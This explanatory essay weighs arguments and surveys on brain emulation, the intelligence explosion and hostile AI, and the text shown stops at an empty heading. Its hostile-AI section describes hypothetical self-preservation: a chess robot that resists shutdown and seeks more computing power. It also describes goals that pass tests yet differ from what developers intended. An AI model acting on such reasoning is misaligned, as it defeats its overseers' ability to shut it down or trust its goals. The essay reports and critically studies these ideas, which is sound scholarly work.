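# Why some thinkers take brain emulation, the technological singularity and hostile AI seriously

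## What the three scenarios are and what giving them credence means

Brain emulation, the technological singularity and hostile artificial intelligence (AI) are three scenarios for the future that most people know from novels and films. Brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. The technological singularity is a period of unpredictable change that its forecasters expect to begin once machines can design better machines. Hostile AI is AI whose aims lead it to act against people.

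Some well-informed people also treat these scenarios as forecasts, though experts disagree about how likely they are. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate along with two higher ones: about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. At the start of the decade, according to Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the "deep learning" behind most recent AI, both thought the matter was of minimal concern. By 2023 Bengio put the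 chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, a figure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites in support of a halt.

### The scenarios in weak and strong form

One can make a weak claim about each scenario, that it is possible in principle, or a strong claim, that it is likely within decades. Much of the disagreement comes from one side defending the weak claim while the other attacks the strong one.

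The weak form of the brain emulation scenario is that a brain is a physical system whose workings a computer could reproduce. Even this is disputed. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of AI speculation, Grba (2025) points to researchers who hold that intelligence and consciousness are evolved biological phenomena that no program could carry over to another material. The strong form adds a date and claims about brain scanners, models of nerve cells and computing power. Writers who suppose that the person survives the copying call it mind uploading, which adds a further claim about what makes someone the same person. The idea appears in fiction at least as early as Frederik Pohl's story "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), where a company has copied the minds of dead townspeople into small machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for it as a real prospect in *Mind Children* (1988),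 describing a robot surgeon that simulates a brain layer by layer while removing it.

The singularity is harder to define. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compared competing accounts and found that the careful ones share three features: superintelligence (minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores lose their meaning), acceleration (growth that itself speeds up) and discontinuity (a turning point past which nobody can foresee events, as nobody can see into a black hole). An intelligence explosion, in which machines that can improve machines produce rapidly growing intelligence, would bring this about. Someone can accept that process but doubt the discontinuity. Eden notes that the physicist Eric Chaisson expects both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to consider the step greater than earlier leaps in the history of complex systems. Some authors also use "singularity"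 for a merger of people with their technology, which they usually present as a good outcome, and Eden blames much of the confusion on this double meaning.

The weak form is that self-improving machines could set off such growth, and the strong form is that they will do so by about the middle of this century. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines build better machines until humans no longer play a part. Eden traces the forecast to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", though Grba holds that von Neumann considered runaway AI and rejected it. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea as the singularity in 1993. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,171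 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, the first step in Good's and Vinge's accounts.

"Hostile AI" is a slightly misleading name, because most people who fear it expect machines to be indifferent to us, not to hate us. Eden found that nearly all serious authors reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films as a projection of human traits onto machines. They worry about a capable system that pursues some other goal and uses up what people need to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once wrote that such a system more probably "simply doesn't care about us much either way", and includes a similar line from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The weak form of the scenario is that a machine could have aims that conflict with ours and the means to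 act on them. The strong form is that such a machine will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity within decades. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers having killed almost everyone. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that at some stage we should have "to expect the machines to take control".

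Someone who gives credence to one scenario need not give the same credence to the others. Bostrom treats brain emulation as one route to superintelligence, but AI could bring about an intelligence explosion without emulation, and the resulting machines could be docile.

### Credence, and how evidence should change it

A credence is the degree of belief a person gives a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in hostile AI finds it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The number describes that person's belief rather than an observed frequency, since there are no data on how often civilisations survive building AI.

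This leads to a common complaint about "p(doom)", the industry's term for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Katja Grace, who runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, partly agrees in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She calls the survey's numbers rough estimates and would prefer trustworthy quantitative models wherever they exist. But a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology has to rely on some guess anyway, and she thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. Shendruk is right that the percentage sign adds no authority, but a person can still handle a credence well or badly, because probability theory has a rule for how evidence should change it.

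The rule is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Here P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is the credence afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence was if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is how likely it was if the hypothesis is false.

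Suppose a woman gives 10% credence to the claim that machines will do AI research without human help by 2035. A laboratory then announces that its system has finished a month-long research project alone. She thinks such an announcement is 60% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. Out of 100 imaginary cases, the claim is true in 10, and the laboratory makes the announcement in 6 of those. The claim is false in the other 90, and the laboratory makes the announcement in 18 of those. The claim is therefore true in 6 of the 24 cases with an announcement, so her credence should rise from 10% to 25%.

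Her credence rose because of the ratio of 60 to 20. If the announcement had been equally likely either way, her credence should have stayed at 10%, however striking the news. Similarly, a gripping film about a machine revolt is not evidence that one is coming if studios would be just as likely to make it either way. Her final credence also depended on where she started. A man who started at 0.1% and agreed with her about both likelihoods would finish at 0.3%. She would still be more than eighty times as confident as he is, even though both had read the same news and reasoned correctly.

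### Possible, probable, worth preparing for, absorbing

Thinking a scenario is possible only means giving it a credence above zero. A neuroscientist may be sure that a computer could emulate a brain but expect that nobody alive today will see it happen. Thinking a scenario is probable means giving it a high credence, usually taken to be more than one half. Fewer people do this than the headlines suggest, since someone whose credence in a catastrophe is "above 10%" may still believe that humanity will most likely survive.

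Whether a scenario is worth preparing for depends on the credence we give it, the stakes, and the resources preparation would take. People insure their homes against fires they do not expect. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, citing "a real risk" without giving a probability. Current Affairs likens this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the stakes are so large that any probability, however tiny, is enough to justify acting.

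Finding a scenario absorbing doesn't involve judging how likely it is. Someone can be engrossed in *The Matrix*, where machines farm human bodies for electricity, and still give its plot a credence of zero.

People confuse these attitudes in both directions. Eden complains of critics who refute a film's plot and think they have refuted the forecast. Opinion polls can lead to the opposite mistake. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% called them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses how people can hold such a belief and carry on as before. Perhaps many of them do not hold it as a credence. "Somewhat likely" is an easy answer to choose for anyone who finds the idea unsettling or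 has just seen it on the news. Much of the dispute stems from a suspicion that experts do something similar, and that absorption raises their credence without their noticing.

### Who gives the scenarios what credence

The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster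 each gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Most singularity stories require AGI, but AGI alone falls well short of a singularity. A question about AI's total impact by 2040 comes closer to measuring credence in one. It used a ten-level scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters 8.5%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in the summer of 2025, expectations had risen by 0.20 of a level for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

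The next round, from 19 May to 10 June, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results but not the number of participants. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. By these answers, credence in a catastrophe depends heavily on credence in fast progress. The answers measure credence in hostile AI only loosely, however, because a disaster that people cause with AI's help could also count, and killing 10% of humanity is far short of killing everyone.

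Surveys have asked AI researchers directly about extinction, but the most recent one with published results dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One version of the question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Grace surveyed researchers again in 2024, but those results had not been published when she wrote her defence of the method. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from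 artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 figures as its human comparison. It reports that 241 AI models, given the same question, answered around 10%. Such models learn from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent of human opinion.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the 5%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that they were written from the doomer's point of view and so promote it. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team approached took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. Her best reply is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same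 median, 5%. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a committed minority produced the result. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, since people who have hardly considered a question are the most likely to be influenced by its wording.

Researchers respond differently to an open question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main answer, as the team explains in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). The response rate was 4%, and the fieldwork took place in the summer of 2024. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability, think AI is good on balance, and name misinformation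 as the chief worry.

Answers depend on the audience as much as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers at Harvard University put nearly the same extinction question to people who had chosen to attend, and their average answer before the talks was 50.5%. In November, Sandle (2026) described a newer poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Because that is a view about what is worth doing, we can't infer a credence from it.

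There is no good survey of this kind on brain emulation. The nearest substitute is a study in *PLOS One*, for which the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues questioned 312 neuroscientists, mainly about preserving brains and recovering memories from them. On average, the respondents put the chance that we will one day be able to emulate a human brain at 40%, Gizmodo reported. They expected scientists to recover memories from dead roundworms by 2045, from mice by 2065 and from humans by 2125, according to Futurism. Most agreed that memory has a physical basis but disagreed about what it is, so the 40% depends on a mechanism that neuroscience has yet to identify. Taken at face value, these answers give real support to the weak form of the scenario but imply that the strong form's timeline is about a century too early.

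## The view that the scenarios follow from ordinary premises

People who expect brain emulation, an intelligence explosion or hostile AI usually think each scenario follows from a short argument whose premises most scientists would accept individually. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wrote out several of these arguments as numbered steps in *The Singularity* (2010), so that an opponent would have to choose a step to deny and could see what denying it implies.

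### Copying a brain

As Chalmers states it, the argument for brain emulation starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. The next premise is that we will be able to emulate this machine before long. The emulation would behave roughly as the original does, so it would count as human-level artificial intelligence.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made the engineering case in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a "roadmap" that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The plan is to scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run it. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to understand intelligence first, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read. Engineers would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

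Copying the inside of a brain is different from imitating its output. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if we ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would either contain the memory or lack it, because it copies the processes that produced the diary.

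Several well-known thinkers deny, or seem to deny, that the brain is a machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem (a proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable) that human minds surpass every machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer program could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose and Dreyfus still describe a mechanism. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus thinks it works without symbolic rules, so engineers might build a device that works the same way. This reply supports the possibility of artificial intelligence more than that of brain emulation, because if Penrose is right, an ordinary computer could not run the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume explicitly that brain activity is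 computable, or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour.

A dualist can still hold that something nonphysical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this version, though he doesn't regard the matter as closed. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block separately object that a perfect emulation might have no mind. Their objection doesn't affect forecasts of what emulations could do, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as one.

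Far more depends on the claim that a computer could reproduce the brain's relevant workings, because nobody knows which workings are relevant. Emulation requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail a model can ignore everything smaller and still behave correctly. A laser has this property, since physicists can predict its light without tracking individual atoms, but a turbulent fluid doesn't, because its smallest swirls affect its largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

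The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from broad modules of thought at level 1 down to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. The choice of level largely determines the estimated date of emulation. The table gives the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain and of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

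| Level in Sandberg and Bostrom | What the model adds | Operations per second | Year, on the trend for ordinary computers | Year, on the trend for supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons, state of each connection | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within parts of cells | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 |
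| 8 | Proteins and the states of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2201 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century. The faster trend, based on supercomputers, puts the date well before then. The slower trend does so only with a budget of $1 billion, which moves the date from 2068 to about 2049. If emulation needs level 6, the dates are 19 years later on the slower trend and 11 years later on the faster one. All these dates assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at the rates seen before 2008.

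Neuroscientists still disagree about the level of detail that emulation would require. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the survey of 312 neuroscientists that put human emulation around 2125. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in how neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular detail, which favours the coarser levels. But when asked what someone would have to read from a preserved brain to extract a memory, a majority thought that the types and locations of individual biomolecules would matter in at least some instances.

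The survey asked respondents to imagine having a preserved brain, a complete map of its structure, and recordings of brain activity only from other members of the same species. They then estimated the probability that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median was 40%, which the press presented as the answer to a broader question, the chance of ever emulating a human brain. When respondents imagined also having recordings from that individual's own brain cells, the median rose to 62%, so many of them evidently think that structure alone leaves out something important. Because 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists responded, the exact figures are less trustworthy than the difference between them.

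The best evidence about what a wiring diagram omits comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose wiring researchers first mapped in 1986. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) reports experiments that activated neurons and measured how the signals spread. The results differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift to cells the neuron has no direct connection to. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) provides a draft map of this "wireless" network, which is dense. *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience* (2024) lists other omissions, including hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and differences in strength between connections that look alike.

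Neuropeptides are physical, like synapses, so a more detailed model could include them. They may also matter less in a large brain, where molecules have further to drift. The worm results therefore leave emulation possible, but they make it likely that a map of the wiring would not be enough, and each extra mechanism a model has to include makes emulation harder.

Some enthusiasts hope to leave such details out because they think brains are noisy and redundant, so small inaccuracies will cancel. An article in The New Atlantis, prompted by IBM's 2009 announcement of a "cat-scale" brain simulation, objects that nobody knows which details are noise, and that tiny errors in each unit might add up to wild differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom partly answer this objection by pointing out that a living brain keeps working despite its own noise. A model with errors smaller than that noise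 should therefore be practically indistinguishable from one way in which the original might have carried on. Engineers can aim for that level of accuracy, but they can't tell whether they have reached it without detailed measurements from living brains.

The premise that scanning and computing keep improving has the most quantitative support. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recordings of neural activity carry about a hundred times as much data as in 2008. Researchers have complete wiring maps of adult fruit fly brains, although Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly. A single modern graphics chip is fast enough to run a simplified model of a mouse brain but has too little memory to hold one.

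Progress has been much slower on recording living brains than on mapping dead ones. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm. They consider a full map of a mammal's brain difficult but achievable, because a dead brain can stay under a microscope as long as necessary. Recording every cell of a living brain runs into physical limits. Emulating a mammal would therefore require a reliable way to work out how a neuron behaves from its structure. No one has found one yet, and the roadmap's computing forecasts, even if accurate, don't provide one.

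In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, raises a different objection to the computing premise. He accepts that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation with unlimited memory and time, but points out that real computers have neither. He infers that only something close to living tissue could think like a human at human speed, and that at that point it would be cheaper to make a human, "something we can do in nine months". Sandberg and Bostrom agree that the theory of computation doesn't establish that emulation is practical. But Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow, because whether silicon can match the brain's speed depends on how many operations an emulation needs. That number depends on how much of the brain's detail the emulation must reproduce, which is unsettled.

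### Machines that design better machines

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

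Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, proposed more routes to greater-than-human intelligence. It might arise in computers, in networks, in people closely linked to computers or through biology, and Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030. He compared the change to the arrival of human beings. Other animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, but people can test plans in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such tests much faster still would open a period as different from the human past as human life is from that of other animals.

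A companion argument concerns speed alone. In a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent voice on AI risk, gave in 1996, computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' work. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

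Taken literally, the sum implies infinite speed within four years. Chalmers points out that this is physically impossible, but he sees no reason to think human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

David Chalmers's own version of Good's argument does not rely on infinities. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

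1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each line also carries the qualification "absent defeaters".

Brain emulation would be enough to make the first premise true. Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic might answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat. The first premise now seems the least disputed of the three, judging by the high odds that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave to artificial general intelligence before 2100.

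The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can go on improving. Chalmers observes that the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, reproduction, isn't such a method, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not qualify either, because beyond a certain point improving an emulation only makes it more accurate. Machine learning does qualify, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The premise requires only that intelligence can rise somewhat above ours, so it is compatible with Kelly's objection that everything physical has limits. Kelly also asks why we couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, but as Chalmers says, it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached it.

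The third premise is the important one. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write $I_0$ for the intelligence of the first designer and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the fractional gain at each generation. After $n$ generations,

$$I_n = I_0(1+r_1)(1+r_2)\cdots(1+r_n)$$

If every generation gains 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Good's reasoning fits both cases, because it establishes only that each machine can build a better one. An explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

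The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the returns to AI self-improvement will shrink. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he argues that researchers in most fields find the easy ideas first. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips for decades, but by one estimate each doubling came to need about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in tasks such as playing chess. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity's best-known advocate, similarly told Kelly that each new level of machine intelligence takes exponentially more complexity than the last. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion, but Kurzweil was untroubled because he thought the inputs were also growing exponentially.

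Chalmers had already named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability can have huge effects, since Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing comparable. This reply is weak because the proportionality thesis is that cleverer designers produce proportionately cleverer designers, and the computer Turing designed was not a cleverer designer than he was.

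A better reply starts from the possibility of a population explosion of artificial researchers, an idea that Chalmers mentions only in a footnote and credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Thorstad's eighteenfold increase was in human researchers, who take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a software researcher as often as it can pay for the computing power. The dispute then depends on whether machine research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Neither Good's logic nor the history of human research can settle this, though evidence is starting to emerge as companies hand parts of AI research to AI.

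Kelly would reject the argument at an earlier step, because he denies that intelligence is a single scale. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, he argues, "smarter than humans" means nothing, and no machine could ever qualify as AI+.

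Chalmers had answered this objection seven years earlier by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs an ability that can be used to increase itself, and he suggests programming. If we can build systems that program better than we do, and if better programmers can always build programmers that are better in proportion, then programming ability explodes. Any other ability that rises with it explodes too. This version doesn't use a scale of intelligence, so it doesn't matter where an octopus belongs on one.

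Under this restatement, someone has to show separately that each ability that matters to us rises with programming ability. Chalmers thinks that scientific ability is more likely to do so than happiness. Kelly doubts it even for science, and calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. Thorstad similarly argues that the slowest step in a process limits the speed of the whole. If they are right, an intelligence explosion could transform software and mathematics within months, while new medical treatments would still need years of trials.

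The qualification "absent defeaters" has irritated some of the argument's critics. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and responded on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He took "defeaters" to mean anything that might get in the way, which would reduce the argument to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless it doesn't. The published paper uses the word more narrowly, for something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Diminishing returns would mean that the capacity was never there, so they do not count as a defeater, and the argument still makes a claim that could be false.

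Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motives, either ours or the machines'. We might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might see no advantage in creating its successors. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent such machines, the consensus was that it would not, for fear that a foreign power would build them first. He thinks it is far from obvious that any defeater will occur. Someone who accepts all three premises could still expect a defeater and so think the singularity is unlikely.

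### Machines with other aims

The argument for hostile AI begins with Good's condition that the machine be docile. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an influential version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Another, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that survival, resources and power are useful for most goals. Given these premises, if someone builds a machine more capable than humanity and fails to give it aims that protect people, conflict seems likely, even though nobody intended it.

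The orthogonality thesis is based on a view of intelligence as skill in finding means to an end. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would understand that people find this aim absurd, but this would give it no reason to stop.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk, accepts the premise that intelligence implies no particular goal. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and argues against the pessimists that intelligence therefore doesn't imply a wish to dominate. In his view, people expect such a wish because the clever animals they know best are primates, whose males evolved to compete for rank. He finds it telling that technological prophets rarely imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve any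 problem but with no urge to rule.

Both sides are using the thesis correctly, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Agar and Vilaça (2025) point to a similar gap in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They grant that superintelligence is possible but complain that Bostrom's case for it relies heavily on logical possibility. They remark that a group of friends with an hour to spare could think up many ways for humanity to die out that deserve little worry. Their complaint concerns whether anyone will build a superintelligence, but it applies equally to the goals such a machine might have.

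The instrumental convergence argument is meant to show that hostile AI is likely, not merely possible. Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, since it can't win games while off, and will try to acquire more computing power, since that would help it win. It will do this even though it has no desire for survival or power as such. Eden notes that Bostrom likewise thinks self-preservation could emerge in a superintelligence without anyone programming it.

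A small calculation shows why the premise is persuasive. Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of ten others. If its preferred outcome is chosen at random from the eleven, the machine does better by staying on in ten cases out of eleven, because staying on keeps more outcomes within reach.

Pinker's remarks about primates therefore don't apply to Omohundro's robot, whose goals never included dominating anyone. He has a separate reply to the worry that a system might pursue one goal, such as commandeering energy, so cleverly that it endangers people. He says this assumes that AI will arrive faster than engineers can design precautions. He expects them to build in safeguards as a matter of common sense, as the makers of table saws do, and to learn from each small step. The comparison is imperfect, because a table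 saw cannot look for ways around its own guard. But his reply depends mainly on progress being slow. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" in 2015, and few people would say so now. His disagreement with Bostrom is thus largely about the intelligence explosion. If the argument for an explosion fails, there is time for trial and error, and the case for hostile AI loses much of its urgency.

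Philosophers have recently challenged instrumental convergence itself. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), used decision theory to study what a superintelligent agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. He found some of the tendencies that Bostrom predicted. Such an agent leans towards keeping its present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), agrees that the premise contains some truth but points out that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. He thinks the premise predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance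 of gaining near-total power, which is the situation that most worries Bostrom. Tarsney's criticism therefore narrows the argument without removing its central case.

A more basic difficulty is that a machine's goals will not be random, because developers choose what to train for and try hard to exclude the aims that lead to conflict. In the eleven-outcome example, a developer who made "accept being switched off" the machine's favourite outcome would have solved the problem. Bostrom's side answers that a developer may aim at one goal and produce another that looks the same in every test. The argument then needs a premise about how often training goes wrong in this way, and neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence supplies one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave this step its own probability when he estimated the overall risk.

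Chalmers expects a machine that began as an emulated human to keep roughly human values. These values are imperfect, but we know their faults well, so he thinks the risks may be smaller than with AI built in other ways. On his account, success with brain emulation would be a reason to think hostile AI less likely.

### Observation and extrapolation

Observation supports the claim that brains store memories in a lasting physical form. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the circulation stops and the brain's electrical activity ceases. Old memories survive this, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite as evidence that they don't depend on continuous activity. It is also well documented that the cost of mapping neurons has fallen and that evolution produced human intelligence. A programmer can make a strong chess program play to lose by reversing the way it scores positions, which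 shows on a small scale that the same skill can serve different goals.

The assumption that a brain can be modelled at a practical level of detail is an extrapolation. Nobody has yet confirmed it by faithfully emulating an animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. Proportionality is a bolder extrapolation, because it extends from evidence about human designers to machines more capable than they are. Instrumental convergence rests partly on mathematical results about idealised agents with random desires, and applying those results to systems that companies train for a purpose is also an extrapolation.

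Observation therefore best supports the weak forms of the claims, that the scenarios are possible in principle. The strong forms depend on the extrapolations, some of which can be tested. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect complete structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and then find out which details a model can omit and still behave like the animal.

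## The view that strange and improbable futures still deserve attention

Someone can doubt all of those extrapolations and still think that brain emulation, an intelligence explosion and hostile AI deserve serious attention. A forecast's strangeness may be only weak evidence against it, since much of the present would have sounded absurd a century ago. The stakes may also be large enough to justify preparing for outcomes that will probably never happen.

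### How much strangeness counts

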